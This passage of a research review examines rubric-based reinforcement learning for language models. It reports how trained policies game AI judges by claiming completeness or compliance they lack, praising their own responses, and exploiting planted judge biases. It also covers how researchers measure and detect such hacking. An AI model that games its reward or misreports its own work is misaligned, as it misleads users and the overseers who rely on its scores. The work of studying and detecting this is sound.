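Later results on the same questions are modest. Liu and colleagues tested one policy from each method with ten orders of the answer choices. The untrained model averaged 37.0 percent, the five policies trained with a single judge averaged 36.1 to 38.4 percent, and the RaRE policy averaged 39.3 percent. The differences between RaRE and the single-judge policies were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's score by 2.4 points, or about five questions. The gains were 2.6 to 4.9 points on their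 open-ended science benchmarks, with Gemma-4-31B-it as the grader.

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, by Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, reports that training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on rubrics drawn from scientific and technical documents also improved it on two mathematics benchmarks and two sets of GPQA questions. They compare the trained model with the model before training, so another reward might have improved it as much.

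Yu and colleagues compared rubrics with an exact check of the final answer. They trained the same vision-language model with each reward on three datasets of questions about images and measured its average score on 15 benchmarks. The average was 77.7 with rubrics and 76.4 with the exact check on the first dataset, 78.1 and 76.4 on the second, and 78.2 and 77.4 on the third. Matching rules graded benchmark answers that had a fixed form, and GPT-4o-mini graded the rest. For both methods, Yu and colleagues reported the saved version of the model that scored best on these same benchmarks. The rubric method also used programs to check many criteria and a specially trained judge, so the gain of 0.8 to 1.7 points is the effect of the whole system.

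There is therefore reasonable independent evidence that training on rubrics improves on the starting model, most clearly from the experts who compared research plans. It is less certain that rubrics are better than other rewards. On IFEval, RLCF did better than training with the same judge without a checklist, but Weng and colleagues found that rubrics and overall scores tied. The largest reported advantages are on HealthBench, which is also graded with a rubric.

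### Open-ended writing and commercial models

*Reinforcement Learning With Rubric Anchors*, from August 2025, applied rubrics to writing and other open-ended tasks on a larger scale. The researchers collected more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models or both, and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on just over 5,000 examples. They report that the model improved by 5.2 percent on open-ended benchmarks, especially in the humanities, and outscored the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 by 2.4 percent. They also used rubrics to make the model's writing sound less like typical AI text.

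*RubricHub* reports a HealthBench score of 69.3 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, higher than any score in the controlled comparisons. The model was first trained to imitate responses that did well on rubrics, then trained with reinforcement learning on rubric rewards. HealthBench also uses rubrics for scoring, so it suits this training well, and much of the difference from the earlier scores could come from the stronger starting model.

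Major developers also train models using criteria scored by AI judges. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own judgements, combined by voting, as feedback on open-ended questions. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's developers report using rubric-guided training data and a reward model that writes out its judgements for tasks that are hard to verify. GLM-5's developers define criteria for chat and role-play that include creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. The survey also names Kimi K2 and Qwen3 among the models whose training or data preparation appears to include such criteria, but notes that developers often document these practices only in part.

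Benchmark results for finished models don't show what training on rubrics contributed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in 350 of 527 comparisons on writing reports in Chinese, but the two models differ in their data, size and entire training process.

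## When the judge credits content that is not there

The fourth premise was that the method still works when a model is trained to raise the score. The method can fail even if every criterion is sound, because training also reinforces responses that the judge wrongly passes.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the extent of this problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. Each subject had one run with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the policy's responses, but its grades were not used in training. The panel used the same rubrics, weights and instructions as the training judge, so any gap between their scores comes from differences in their verdicts.

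### A weak judge and a strong one

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the panel's majority verdicts on the untrained policy's responses:

| Judge | Agreed, medicine | Agreed, science | Wrong passes, medicine | Wrong passes, science | Wrong fails, medicine | Wrong fails, science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
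| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The three figures for each subject add up to 100, apart from rounding, so the errors are shares of all verdicts, not the rates at which a judge passes unmet criteria or fails met ones. The panel's scores suggest that the untrained policy met only about a quarter of the medical criteria. If so, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed about 14 percent of the unmet criteria and wrongly failed about 27 percent of the met ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites the table's figures for GPT-4o-mini as evidence that rubric judges err mostly by passing unmet criteria. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were of that kind, but in medicine this was because far more criteria were unmet than met. In science, it was lenient by both count and rate.

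Wrong passes are still the more dangerous error in training. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) points out that a judge that passes bad citations gives the policy something to exploit, while one that rejects good citations makes rewards rare and may teach the policy to hedge or cite less. GPT-OSS-120B is a strong judge of these medical and science rubrics, but it rejected 47 percent of the supported citations in that paper's benchmark.

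### Measuring wrong credit

Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer 300 test prompts. They call a criterion newly credited if the training judge passes it now but failed it at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject:

$$E=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if it is newly credited, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three reference judges reject it. Otherwise $N_k$ and $J_k$ are 0. The real calculation pools the criteria for all 300 prompts, but an invented rubric with ten criteria shows how it works:

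| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Reference judges that pass it now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | Pass | Pass | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | Pass | Pass | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Pass | Pass | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | Pass | Fail | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | Fail | Pass | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | Fail | Pass | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | Fail | Pass | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | Fail | Pass | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | Fail | Fail | 0 |
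| 10 | 3 | Fail | Fail | 3 |

The training reward has risen from 14/35 (0.40) to 26/35 (0.74). The newly credited criteria, 5 to 8, have a total weight of 14. All three reference judges reject criteria 5 and 8, which have a total weight of 7, so the exploitation rate is 7/14, or 50 percent. Criterion 2 doesn't count because it was already wrongly credited, and criterion 6 doesn't count as wrong because one reference judge accepts it. If rejection by two of the three judges were enough, the rate would be 10/14, or 71 percent, so the published rates are probably too low.

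### What happened during training

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points, so using a larger policy didn't prevent the problem.

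Much of the initial 39 percent is probably ordinary judge error, since the policy had had little time to learn to exploit the judge. The later rise is more worrying, but the policy may not be the cause. It may be learning to write what the judge wrongly accepts, or real improvements may be running out while wrong passes continue at the same rate and so make up more of the new credit.

A measure that covers all criteria, not just the newly credited ones, avoids this difficulty. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared a judge from the same family as the training judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on HealthBench's consensus criteria. The share of criteria on which the first judge passed the response and DeepSeek failed it rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half after. Yang and colleagues track a similar share, which they call the overclaim fraction, and note that a constant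 bias in one judge can't by itself widen the gap between two judges.

Training with the weak judge did improve the policy for a while. In medicine, the reference panel's score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.379 after 250 updates, then slipped to 0.360 by update 450. HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 graded, followed a similar course:

| Updates | GPT-4o-mini as training judge | GPT-OSS-120B as training judge |
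| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The drop after update 200 is only 1.5 points, and each column comes from a single training run. But the panel's score also fell late in the run, while the training judge's score kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues say the policy trained with the strong judge improved to the end, but its HealthBench score was roughly flat after update 350.

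The panel can also be wrong. On about 3,200 expert labels in each subject, its members scored a macro-F1 (the average of F1 for passes and F1 for fails) between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B did as well as the panel members, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. Experts may therefore agree with some of the credit that counts as wrong in the strong-judge runs. The experts had labelled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so this comparison doesn't measure the panel's accuracy on responses from late in training.

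### Deciding when to stop

In the weak-judge runs, the training judge's score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint, long after the score from a panel of three frontier models had stopped rising. The training judge's score therefore couldn't be used to decide when to stop training. The panel can find a better stopping point, but running it at every checkpoint is expensive.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's system prompt and sampled ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the same policy finds those responses with the rubric in view and without it:

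$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}}-\ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of a response. Suppose the typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is ln(0.40/0.50), or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to about −0.11. A gap closer to zero means the policy has become more likely to produce without the rubric what it would produce with it.

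This is a useful target because a model that can read the rubric already does well on it. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel gave the untrained policy 0.25 without the rubric and 0.75 when the policy could read it. The score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, so a worsening target doesn't explain why the gap shrank.

Within each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Both curves rise early in training, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The timing is better evidence, since in every run the gap came closest to zero within 100 updates of the panel's highest score. Response length doesn't explain this. Medical responses grew more with the weak judge (to 4.1 times their original length) than with the strong one (2.8 times), yet the gap stalled with the weak judge and kept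 closing with the strong one.

Stopping at the right time helped only a little in these experiments. Across the three policy sizes trained with the weak judge, stopping when the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13 percent of the reference reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 percent for stopping at the training reward's peak. You also can't tell from the gap which criteria the judge gets wrong, or whether the rubric leaves out something important.

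Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, use the same difference to train the policy. The policy writes a response without the rubric. A frozen copy of the starting model, given the rubric, then computes next-token probabilities at each position in that response, and training moves the policy's probabilities towards them. This method uses no judge, so the policy has no verdicts to exploit. Across four models, the average gain was 6.1 points on medical benchmarks and 4.9 on science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GRPO needed about a million judge calls for the medical prompts alone. With a stronger, more expensive judge, though, GRPO sometimes did better.

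### Three kinds of wrong credit

To find out how the training judges went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 read the criterion and every judge's explanation, then described the mistake in one sentence without mentioning the subject. They grouped these descriptions into three kinds of error. The examples here are invented responses to the bicarbonate question:

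| Error | Share | Criterion | Response that the judge passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours and a repeat blood test | Recommends the dose but no blood test |
| Inferring unstated content | 34.6% | Warns that correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous | Advises a partial dose but mentions no danger |
| Accepting a related but different claim | 29.4% | Warns that too much bicarbonate can lower blood potassium | Warns that too much bicarbonate can raise blood sodium |

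All three responses contain sensible advice, which is probably why a judge would pass them. Peng and colleagues found the same kind of error on fixed research reports. One judge passed a table row because it included the market, the study period and the main conclusion, although other required fields were missing.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much wrong credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed between subjects or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors reflect basic limits of judging with rubrics. The rubrics may explain much of the similarity, because both judges applied the same criteria under the same instructions, and a compound criterion tends to cause the same mistake in any judge. The three error categories are also broad enough to cover most ways of wrongly passing a presence criterion.

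If the criteria are part of the cause, rewriting them may help even without a better judge. In 32.9 percent of all cases, the judge overlooked one of several conditions joined in a single criterion. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend splitting such criteria, so that the judge would assess each condition separately. Stricter instructions would probably help less, since the judges were already told to pass a criterion only if the response met every part of it.

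A judge that has the answer may more easily infer content that a response leaves out. Yu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 deliberately faulty responses to questions about images, including 250 responses that analysed the question but never gave a final answer. Their judge normally can't see the image, and it wrongly gave credit in 11.5 percent of checks on those 250 responses. The rate rose to 14.1 percent when the judge could see the image, and to 15.7 percent when it had unrestricted access, including to the target values. On ordinary responses, accuracy was between 94.6 and 95.0 percent in all three conditions, so a standard accuracy test would have missed the problem.

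When a criterion states the fact being checked, the judge may credit a response that doesn't contain that fact. For example, if the criterion names the right dose, the judge may accept a vague response as having given it.

### Responses that only claim to answer

A policy can also earn credit by describing the answer it was supposed to write. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a policy to imitate complete responses from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize the score. They then trained the policy further with GRPO on RubricHub's science prompts, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 updates, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2 percent of the policy's responses for mentions of the rubric or statements about their own quality.

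One prompt asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a physics formula for how likely a system is to be in each of its possible states. The response said that it contained the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks. A response from another policy, which contained actual formulas, scored 0.648.

Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to ignore such claims and to quote the text that met each criterion about content. The average score over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Nearly all of the drop came from the judge's new verdicts, and checking its quotations against the responses removed only another 0.02. The judge could evidently recognize most of the empty claims once its instructions mentioned them.

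In another run, the larger model had no instruction to maximize the score, but the policy still learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, the policy wrote notes, including an instruction to provide a quantitative example, but didn't provide one. The judge gave this response 30 points out of 30. Regrading lowered the run's average from 0.677 to 0.362.

These tricks were rare in a policy with a different first stage. In that stage, the policy generated its own responses and learned from the larger model's next-token probabilities, rather than imitating complete responses. This is similar to the method of Rezaei and colleagues. The phrase search flagged only 1.7 percent of the policy's responses, and regrading changed its average score from 0.894 to 0.889. Regrading covered only the flagged responses, so the small change doesn't show that the others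 would keep their scores under the stricter instructions.

The paper's main comparison, in which GPT-4o-mini graded every response and had to quote evidence, also found a much smaller difference between the two approaches. On the science prompts, the 7-billion-parameter policies scored 0.815 after imitation and 0.829 after the alternative. This comparison used a different grader and may also have used different saved versions of the policies.

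### Giving credit only for evidence

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) call it vacuous credit when the judge passes a criterion although the response completely lacks the required information or action. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent (a tube that holds an artery open) and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

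Qwen3-8B was trained on HealthBench in two runs, one with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other with GPT-5.4-mini. In both runs, the training reward rose while the scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. This is worse than Mahmoud and colleagues' result with GPT-4o-mini, where the panel's score ended higher than it started.

Fan and Yoon then tested whether the judges' credit depended on the required content. They took 1,000 responses that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that could meet it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0 percent of the criteria it had passed before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini still passed 69.8 percent. In a control test that deleted general statements instead, the two judges passed 93.1 and 95.0 percent, respectively. Some responses may have still passed because GPT-5.5 left traces of the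 required content, but deleting that content should have lowered the pass rates far more than it did.

Vacuous credit can cause GRPO to reinforce a response that it would otherwise make less likely. Suppose four responses earn 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and 0.2 of the first response's reward is vacuous. Its 0.6 is above the mean of 0.5, so training makes it more likely. Without the vacuous credit it would earn 0.4, below the new mean of 0.45, and training would make it less likely.

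MetaRubric, their remedy, has the judge give three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion. Satisfaction measures whether the response meets the requirement, coverage whether the required content is present, and support whether the response and the permitted evidence back it up. The credit is the lowest of the three:

$$\rho=\min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support})$$

In the stent example, coverage should be 0, so the response earns nothing for that criterion even if the judge gives it 0.9 for satisfaction. A response that states the wrong sample size for a study has full coverage but should get 0 for satisfaction. The method also caps the rubric reward based on how well the evidence supports the whole response, and lowers the reward for irrelevant, incoherent or padded text.

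The same judge gives all three scores in one call, so a judge that credits the response with a question about the patient's location that isn't there could wrongly credit its coverage too. For most tasks, MetaRubric therefore adds a check that doesn't depend on the judge. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads only the response and answers multiple-choice questions about facts the response should contain. The policy earns extra reward for each question the small model answers correctly, and claiming to be complete wouldn't help the small model find those answers.

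MetaRubric also pairs each prompt with a version that changes one relevant fact, and revises criteria and weights during training. A revision might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The method accepts new wording only if it brings verdicts on held-out responses closer to a reference panel's and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed.

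On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with fixed answers, Qwen3-4B scored 78.4 percent when trained with MetaRubric and 72.4 percent with ordinary GRPO. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO without MetaRubric's checks, reached 76.6 percent. For Qwen3-8B, MetaRubric beat the best variant by only 0.2 points.

Removing the evidence checks while keeping the small model's questions lowered Qwen3-4B's score on the hard part of HealthBench by 1.2 points, and the image-reading version's score on a dental X-ray benchmark by 2.6 points. Freezing the wording and weights of the criteria lowered these scores more, by 3.2 and 4.4 points. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

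## When the judge rewards irrelevant features

In the cases of wrong credit that Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued, the judge applied a criterion too generously. A judge can also raise a score because of a feature irrelevant to the task, such as a friendly closing line, bold headings or a sentence praising the response. One can tell these errors apart by adding or removing the feature and leaving the rest of the response unchanged. If an answer about bicarbonate scores higher once it ends with "This response covers every important point", the judge is rewarding that sentence, because the medical content hasn't changed.

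Both errors can occur together, as when a response omits a derivation but claims to be complete, and the judge therefore marks the derivation criterion as met. But an irrelevant feature can do more damage because it works on many more prompts. A judge that accepts a partial explanation of a dose helps the policy only on prompts whose rubrics have a similar criterion, whereas the policy can add the same closing sentence to every response.

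### Adding a known bias to a judge

With an ordinary judge, it is hard to tell when this kind of hacking begins. Nobody knows the true quality of each response, and the judge may have several biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a test environment, CHERRL, in which they choose the bias themselves. One judge scores the response against the rubric. A second judge looks only for one irrelevant feature, and finding it adds a bonus to the reward:

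$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. Clean scores run from 0 to 1, so the bonus is large. A response that has the feature and a clean score of 0.4 gets 0.9, which beats a response that lacks the feature and has a clean score of 0.8. The policy trains on the biased score, while the researchers record both scores.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, the instruction-following dataset from the VerIF experiments. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. Each run had one of four biases. The lexical bias favoured particular words or phrases, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and the closing phrase "feel free" on HealthBench. The tone bias favoured warm endings, such as blessings. The self-praise bias favoured responses that praise themselves, and the format bias favoured a fixed structure, which on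 VerInstruct meant three marked parts.

A "clean" score has no added bonus, but the first judge may still have biases of its own. As a check, two of the researchers scored responses from 24 randomly chosen training steps. Their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average.

### Two signs that hacking has begun

The first sign is the reward gap, the average difference between the biased and clean scores at a given training step. Each bonus is worth 0.5, so the gap is half the share of responses in which the second judge finds the feature. If it finds the feature in 20 percent of responses, the gap is 0.10.

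The second sign is how common the feature is among responses with a biased score of at least 0.99. Fixed text-matching rules detect the feature, not the second judge. Wang and colleagues smooth both measures over five steps and find the first step where both pass their thresholds. They repeat this for all twelve combinations of three gap thresholds (0.08 to 0.12) and four frequency thresholds (15 to 30 percent). They take the most common result as the onset and use the earliest and latest results as its range.

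These signs overlap more than they might seem to. A response with the feature can reach 0.99 with a clean score of only 0.49, while one without it needs a clean score of 0.99, so the feature will be over-represented among high scorers. Neither sign requires the clean score to fall, although the researchers define reward hacking as growing use of the bias while true quality stays level or declines. The onset marks when the feature spreads, and showing harm requires other evidence.

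### What the policies learned

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs:

| Training data | Bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
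| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

The benchmark is HealthBench for policies trained on HealthBench and the newer IFBench for those trained on VerInstruct. After the onset, the biased score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell.

The policy didn't exploit the judge's tone bias on VerInstruct or its format bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that it rarely wrote responses with the favored tone or format on those tasks. This is plausible, because GRPO can reinforce only what the policy writes. With groups of 16 responses, a feature that appears in one response in a thousand will appear in only about one group in 60.

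All six hacked policies did worse on their benchmark than a policy trained on the clean score alone. On HealthBench, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. The policies trained with the lexical and tone biases finished slightly above the starting model, missing most of the improvement from clean training. On IFBench, clean training raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, and all three hacked policies ended below 31.7. Self-praise did the most damage on both benchmarks, even though the policy took longest to discover it.

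A benchmark scored by an AI judge can miss the damage. On Arena-Hard, the policy that learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 after clean training and 10.3 before any training. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge may reward some of the same features. The differences are small, though, and each policy comes from a single run.

### Why some biases take longer to exploit

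Wang and colleagues propose that a policy discovers a bias sooner if the feature already tends to appear in good responses. Training on the clean part of the reward would then make the feature more common too. They measured this association with an odds ratio over the first 60 training steps, counting a response as good if its clean score was above 0.5. Suppose that 10 of 100 good responses praise themselves and 17 of 100 other responses do. Then

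$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{10/90}{17/83}\approx 0.54$$

which is close to the measured value for self-praise on VerInstruct. A ratio above 1 would mean that self-praise was more common in good responses.

Within each dataset, a higher ratio always goes with an earlier onset, but there are only six runs in total. Across all six, the rank correlation is −0.83, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, about 6 percent of the time.

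Wang and colleagues also ran two of these settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but their figures don't support their claim that the pattern holds there too. If it did, the lexical bias on HealthBench would have a higher odds ratio than the format bias on VerInstruct, because it always took hold earlier. Its odds ratio was instead lower with a bonus of 0.3 (0.79 against 0.88) and with a bonus of 1.0 (0.87 against 0.95). Even with the original bonus, the order reverses if the calculation uses only the first 30 steps. The difference in datasets could explain the mismatch, but then the odds ratio alone is not enough to predict when a bias takes hold.

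How often the policy writes the feature at the start of training may matter more than the odds ratio, which doesn't measure that frequency. The researchers use this to explain why the policy never exploited two of the biases. A feature found in 1 percent of good responses and 2 percent of the rest has nearly the same odds ratio as one found in 10 and 18 percent, but the policy would produce the second far more often.

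The evidence about what happens after the onset is clearer. A feature that is hard to write apparently spreads slowly even when the reward for it is high. The "feel free" phrase went from 20 to 60 percent of responses on HealthBench in 18 to 29 steps, depending on the size of the bonus. The three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent, and a larger bonus didn't speed it up. When asked to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded at least 95 percent of the time with words, tone and self-praise, but only 66 percent of the time with the format.

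### From artificial biases to natural ones

The clean and biased runs differ only in the bonus, so CHERRL gives good evidence that rewarding an irrelevant feature can make it more common in a policy's outputs and make the policy worse at its task. It can't show how common or strong such biases are in ordinary judges. The artificial bonus is the same size on every prompt and is added in full as soon as the feature appears. A judge's natural bias toward confident prose might depend on the subject, increase gradually, or compete with its other preferences. All the runs also used one small policy, and a larger one may learn different ways to exploit the judge.

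A bonus of 0.5 is realistic, however. Wang and colleagues, a different team, found in *OPD Before RL* that telling the judge to ignore unsupported claims lowered one policy's average score by 0.43. That policy had first learned to imitate a larger model that was told not to mention the rubric. References to the rubric still became common during reinforcement learning, presumably because the judge rewarded the few that occurred.

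### Finding the onset in training logs

CHERRL also introduces RHDA, an AI agent that tries to find the onset from training logs. It can read the rubrics, prompts, responses and total rewards, but not the clean scores or the bonuses. It compares responses from early and late in training, hypothesizes what changed, uses Python to count the suspected pattern, then narrows down the step at which the pattern began to spread.

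The agent was off by an average of 20 steps when running on Qwen3.5-plus. Most of that error came from the format run, where it reported step 383 instead of 301 but was still within the range. In the other five runs, it was off by 4 to 16 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by an average of 33 steps with the same model and by 45 to 70 steps with Claude models. A simpler monitor read three responses at each of 16 checkpoints and judged every checkpoint separately. It raised no alarm in three of the six runs, whether or not it could see the rewards.

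Comparing many checkpoints seems essential. In a trial with another model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints. It noticed the hacking but put its onset at step 631, when the true onset was step 116.

RHDA costs only about five cents per run, but the test leaves out much of what a developer would need to know. All six runs tested contained hacking, so the results give no false alarm rate, although two runs without hacking were available to measure it. The agent also had the complete log, so it was dating the onset of hacking after the fact, which is easier than giving a warning during training.

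It could also get the date roughly right but the cause wrong. In the HealthBench run with the lexical bias, it gave growing response length as the cause, although it cited the "feel free" phrase as evidence. In the tone run, it reported that responses were padded with commentary about the response itself. A developer who responded to the first alert by adding a length penalty might leave the rewarded phrase in place.

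### Self-praise with ordinary judges

Policies also learn to praise their own responses when nobody has added a bias. When He and colleagues began training Llama 4 Maverick with RIFL, some responses included claims that "all instructions are followed" or that the response was perfect, and the judge gave them undeserved credit. The team then added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean response without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other requires the last sentence to be complete. Because RIFL's reward is all-or-nothing, a response that fails either criterion gets no reward, whereas a response that fails RLCF's universal requirement can still earn part of the reward.

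He and colleagues say the new criteria fully solved the problem, but they support this only with examples and give no counts. One prompt asks for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. With the added criteria, the policy wrote five jokes and stopped. Without them, it followed each joke with a note on the requirements that joke met, added a statement that the whole set was suitable, and then repeated the set with small revisions until the text broke off. The criterion's wording may still leave a gap, since a judge could rate one short claim of success as not "very verbose".

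Their other defence was to train the judge on human verdicts. Their example is an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party, which had to contain only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the original judge kept rewriting its invitation, each time with a note that it was correcting the number of exclamation marks. The policy trained with the new judge wrote one tidy invitation, but it had ten exclamation marks, a mistake that a program counting them would have caught. The better judge got rid of the commentary but didn't get the policy to follow the instruction.

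*Reinforcement Learning With Rubric Anchors* describes a defence developed after failed runs. The policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, especially in early stages that trained only a few abilities. The researchers examined responses with unusually high rewards, grouped the tricks they found, and wrote a separate rubric against them for all later stages. Under this rubric, a response scores zero if it praises the user's question in the first sentence or praises itself anywhere, however good the rest is. "This is a great question" breaks the first rule, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't, because it praises the subject rather than the question.

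According to the researchers, this veto allowed longer runs by preventing sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless. They give no figures comparing training with and without it. Under GRPO, a veto gives a clear signal because an answer that would otherwise rank first in its group ranks last if it opens with "Great question". The signal disappears if every response in the group opens that way.

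The rules are also narrow enough to get around. Praise for the question would escape the first rule if it came in the second sentence. The second rule covers phrases such as "this article is" followed by a compliment, so a response that gives a user's article a good review could lose its reward if the checker applies the rule literally. Both this defence and RIFL's added criteria target habits that people had already noticed, and a policy may develop new ones.

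### More persuasive but less obedient

Liu and Wang trained policies with several rubric reward models and found that the most accurate of the pairwise ones, Rubric-ARM, produced the worst case of claimed compliance. Pairwise here means that the judge compares two responses side by side. Rubric-ARM picked the preferred response in 66.3 percent of cases on average over eleven test sets, compared with 63.9 percent for Rubric-RM, another pairwise model. All the policies started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

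| Reward and training method | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 72.1 | 74.5 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.1 |
| Rubric-ARM, DPO | 73.9 | 79.5 | 54.4 | 53.5 | 53.4 |
| Rubric-ARM, GRPO | 63.4 | 75.4 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 55.6 |
| Rubric-RM, GRPO | 75.0 | 78.6 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| ReVeR after further training, GRPO | 76.0 | 79.1 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 54.6 |

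After GRPO training, the Rubric-ARM policy scored far below its starting point on MulDimIF and strict IFEval, which both test whether responses obey explicit constraints, but it gained 9.1 points on Arena-Hard. The gain was only 2.5 points with Arena-Hard's style correction, so most of it came from presentation.

Loose IFEval scoring also accepts a response that passes after the scorer removes its first line, its last line or its bold and italic marks. The Rubric-ARM policy did slightly better than the starting policy by this standard, which means that text around the answer was causing its failures. Of the Rubric-ARM policy's 541 responses, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, compared with 10 before training, and 117 opened with a heading or a bold line, compared with 17. A closing sentence in normal sentence case breaks an instruction to write only in capitals. On MulDimIF, the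 Rubric-ARM policy failed 63 percent of the capitalisation constraints, compared with 4 percent for the starting policy.

The same reward model did not cause this harm with DPO, where strict IFEval rose to 73.9. Few of the stored DPO pairs would have contained claims of compliance, whereas under GRPO the policy could make such claims more often with each update if they won comparisons. Rubric-ARM's accuracy on fixed pairs did not reveal this problem. The policy trained with the less accurate Rubric-RM explicitly claimed compliance only once on IFEval, although it also failed 34 percent of the capitalisation constraints. Liu and Wang trained each policy once, so another run with either reward model might give different results.

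A policy can gain on Arena-Hard and lose on IFEval without hacking its reward. Weng and colleagues found the same combination in the Rubric Anchors model, which also scored below its starting model on IFBench. The Rubric Anchors researchers had seen IFEval fall by 5.9 points when they trained only on rubrics for creativity and empathy, and they attributed the drop to a conflict between those goals and strict instruction following. The evidence of hacking is more direct for the Rubric-ARM policy, because the claims of compliance became more common during training and its IFEval score recovered under loose scoring.

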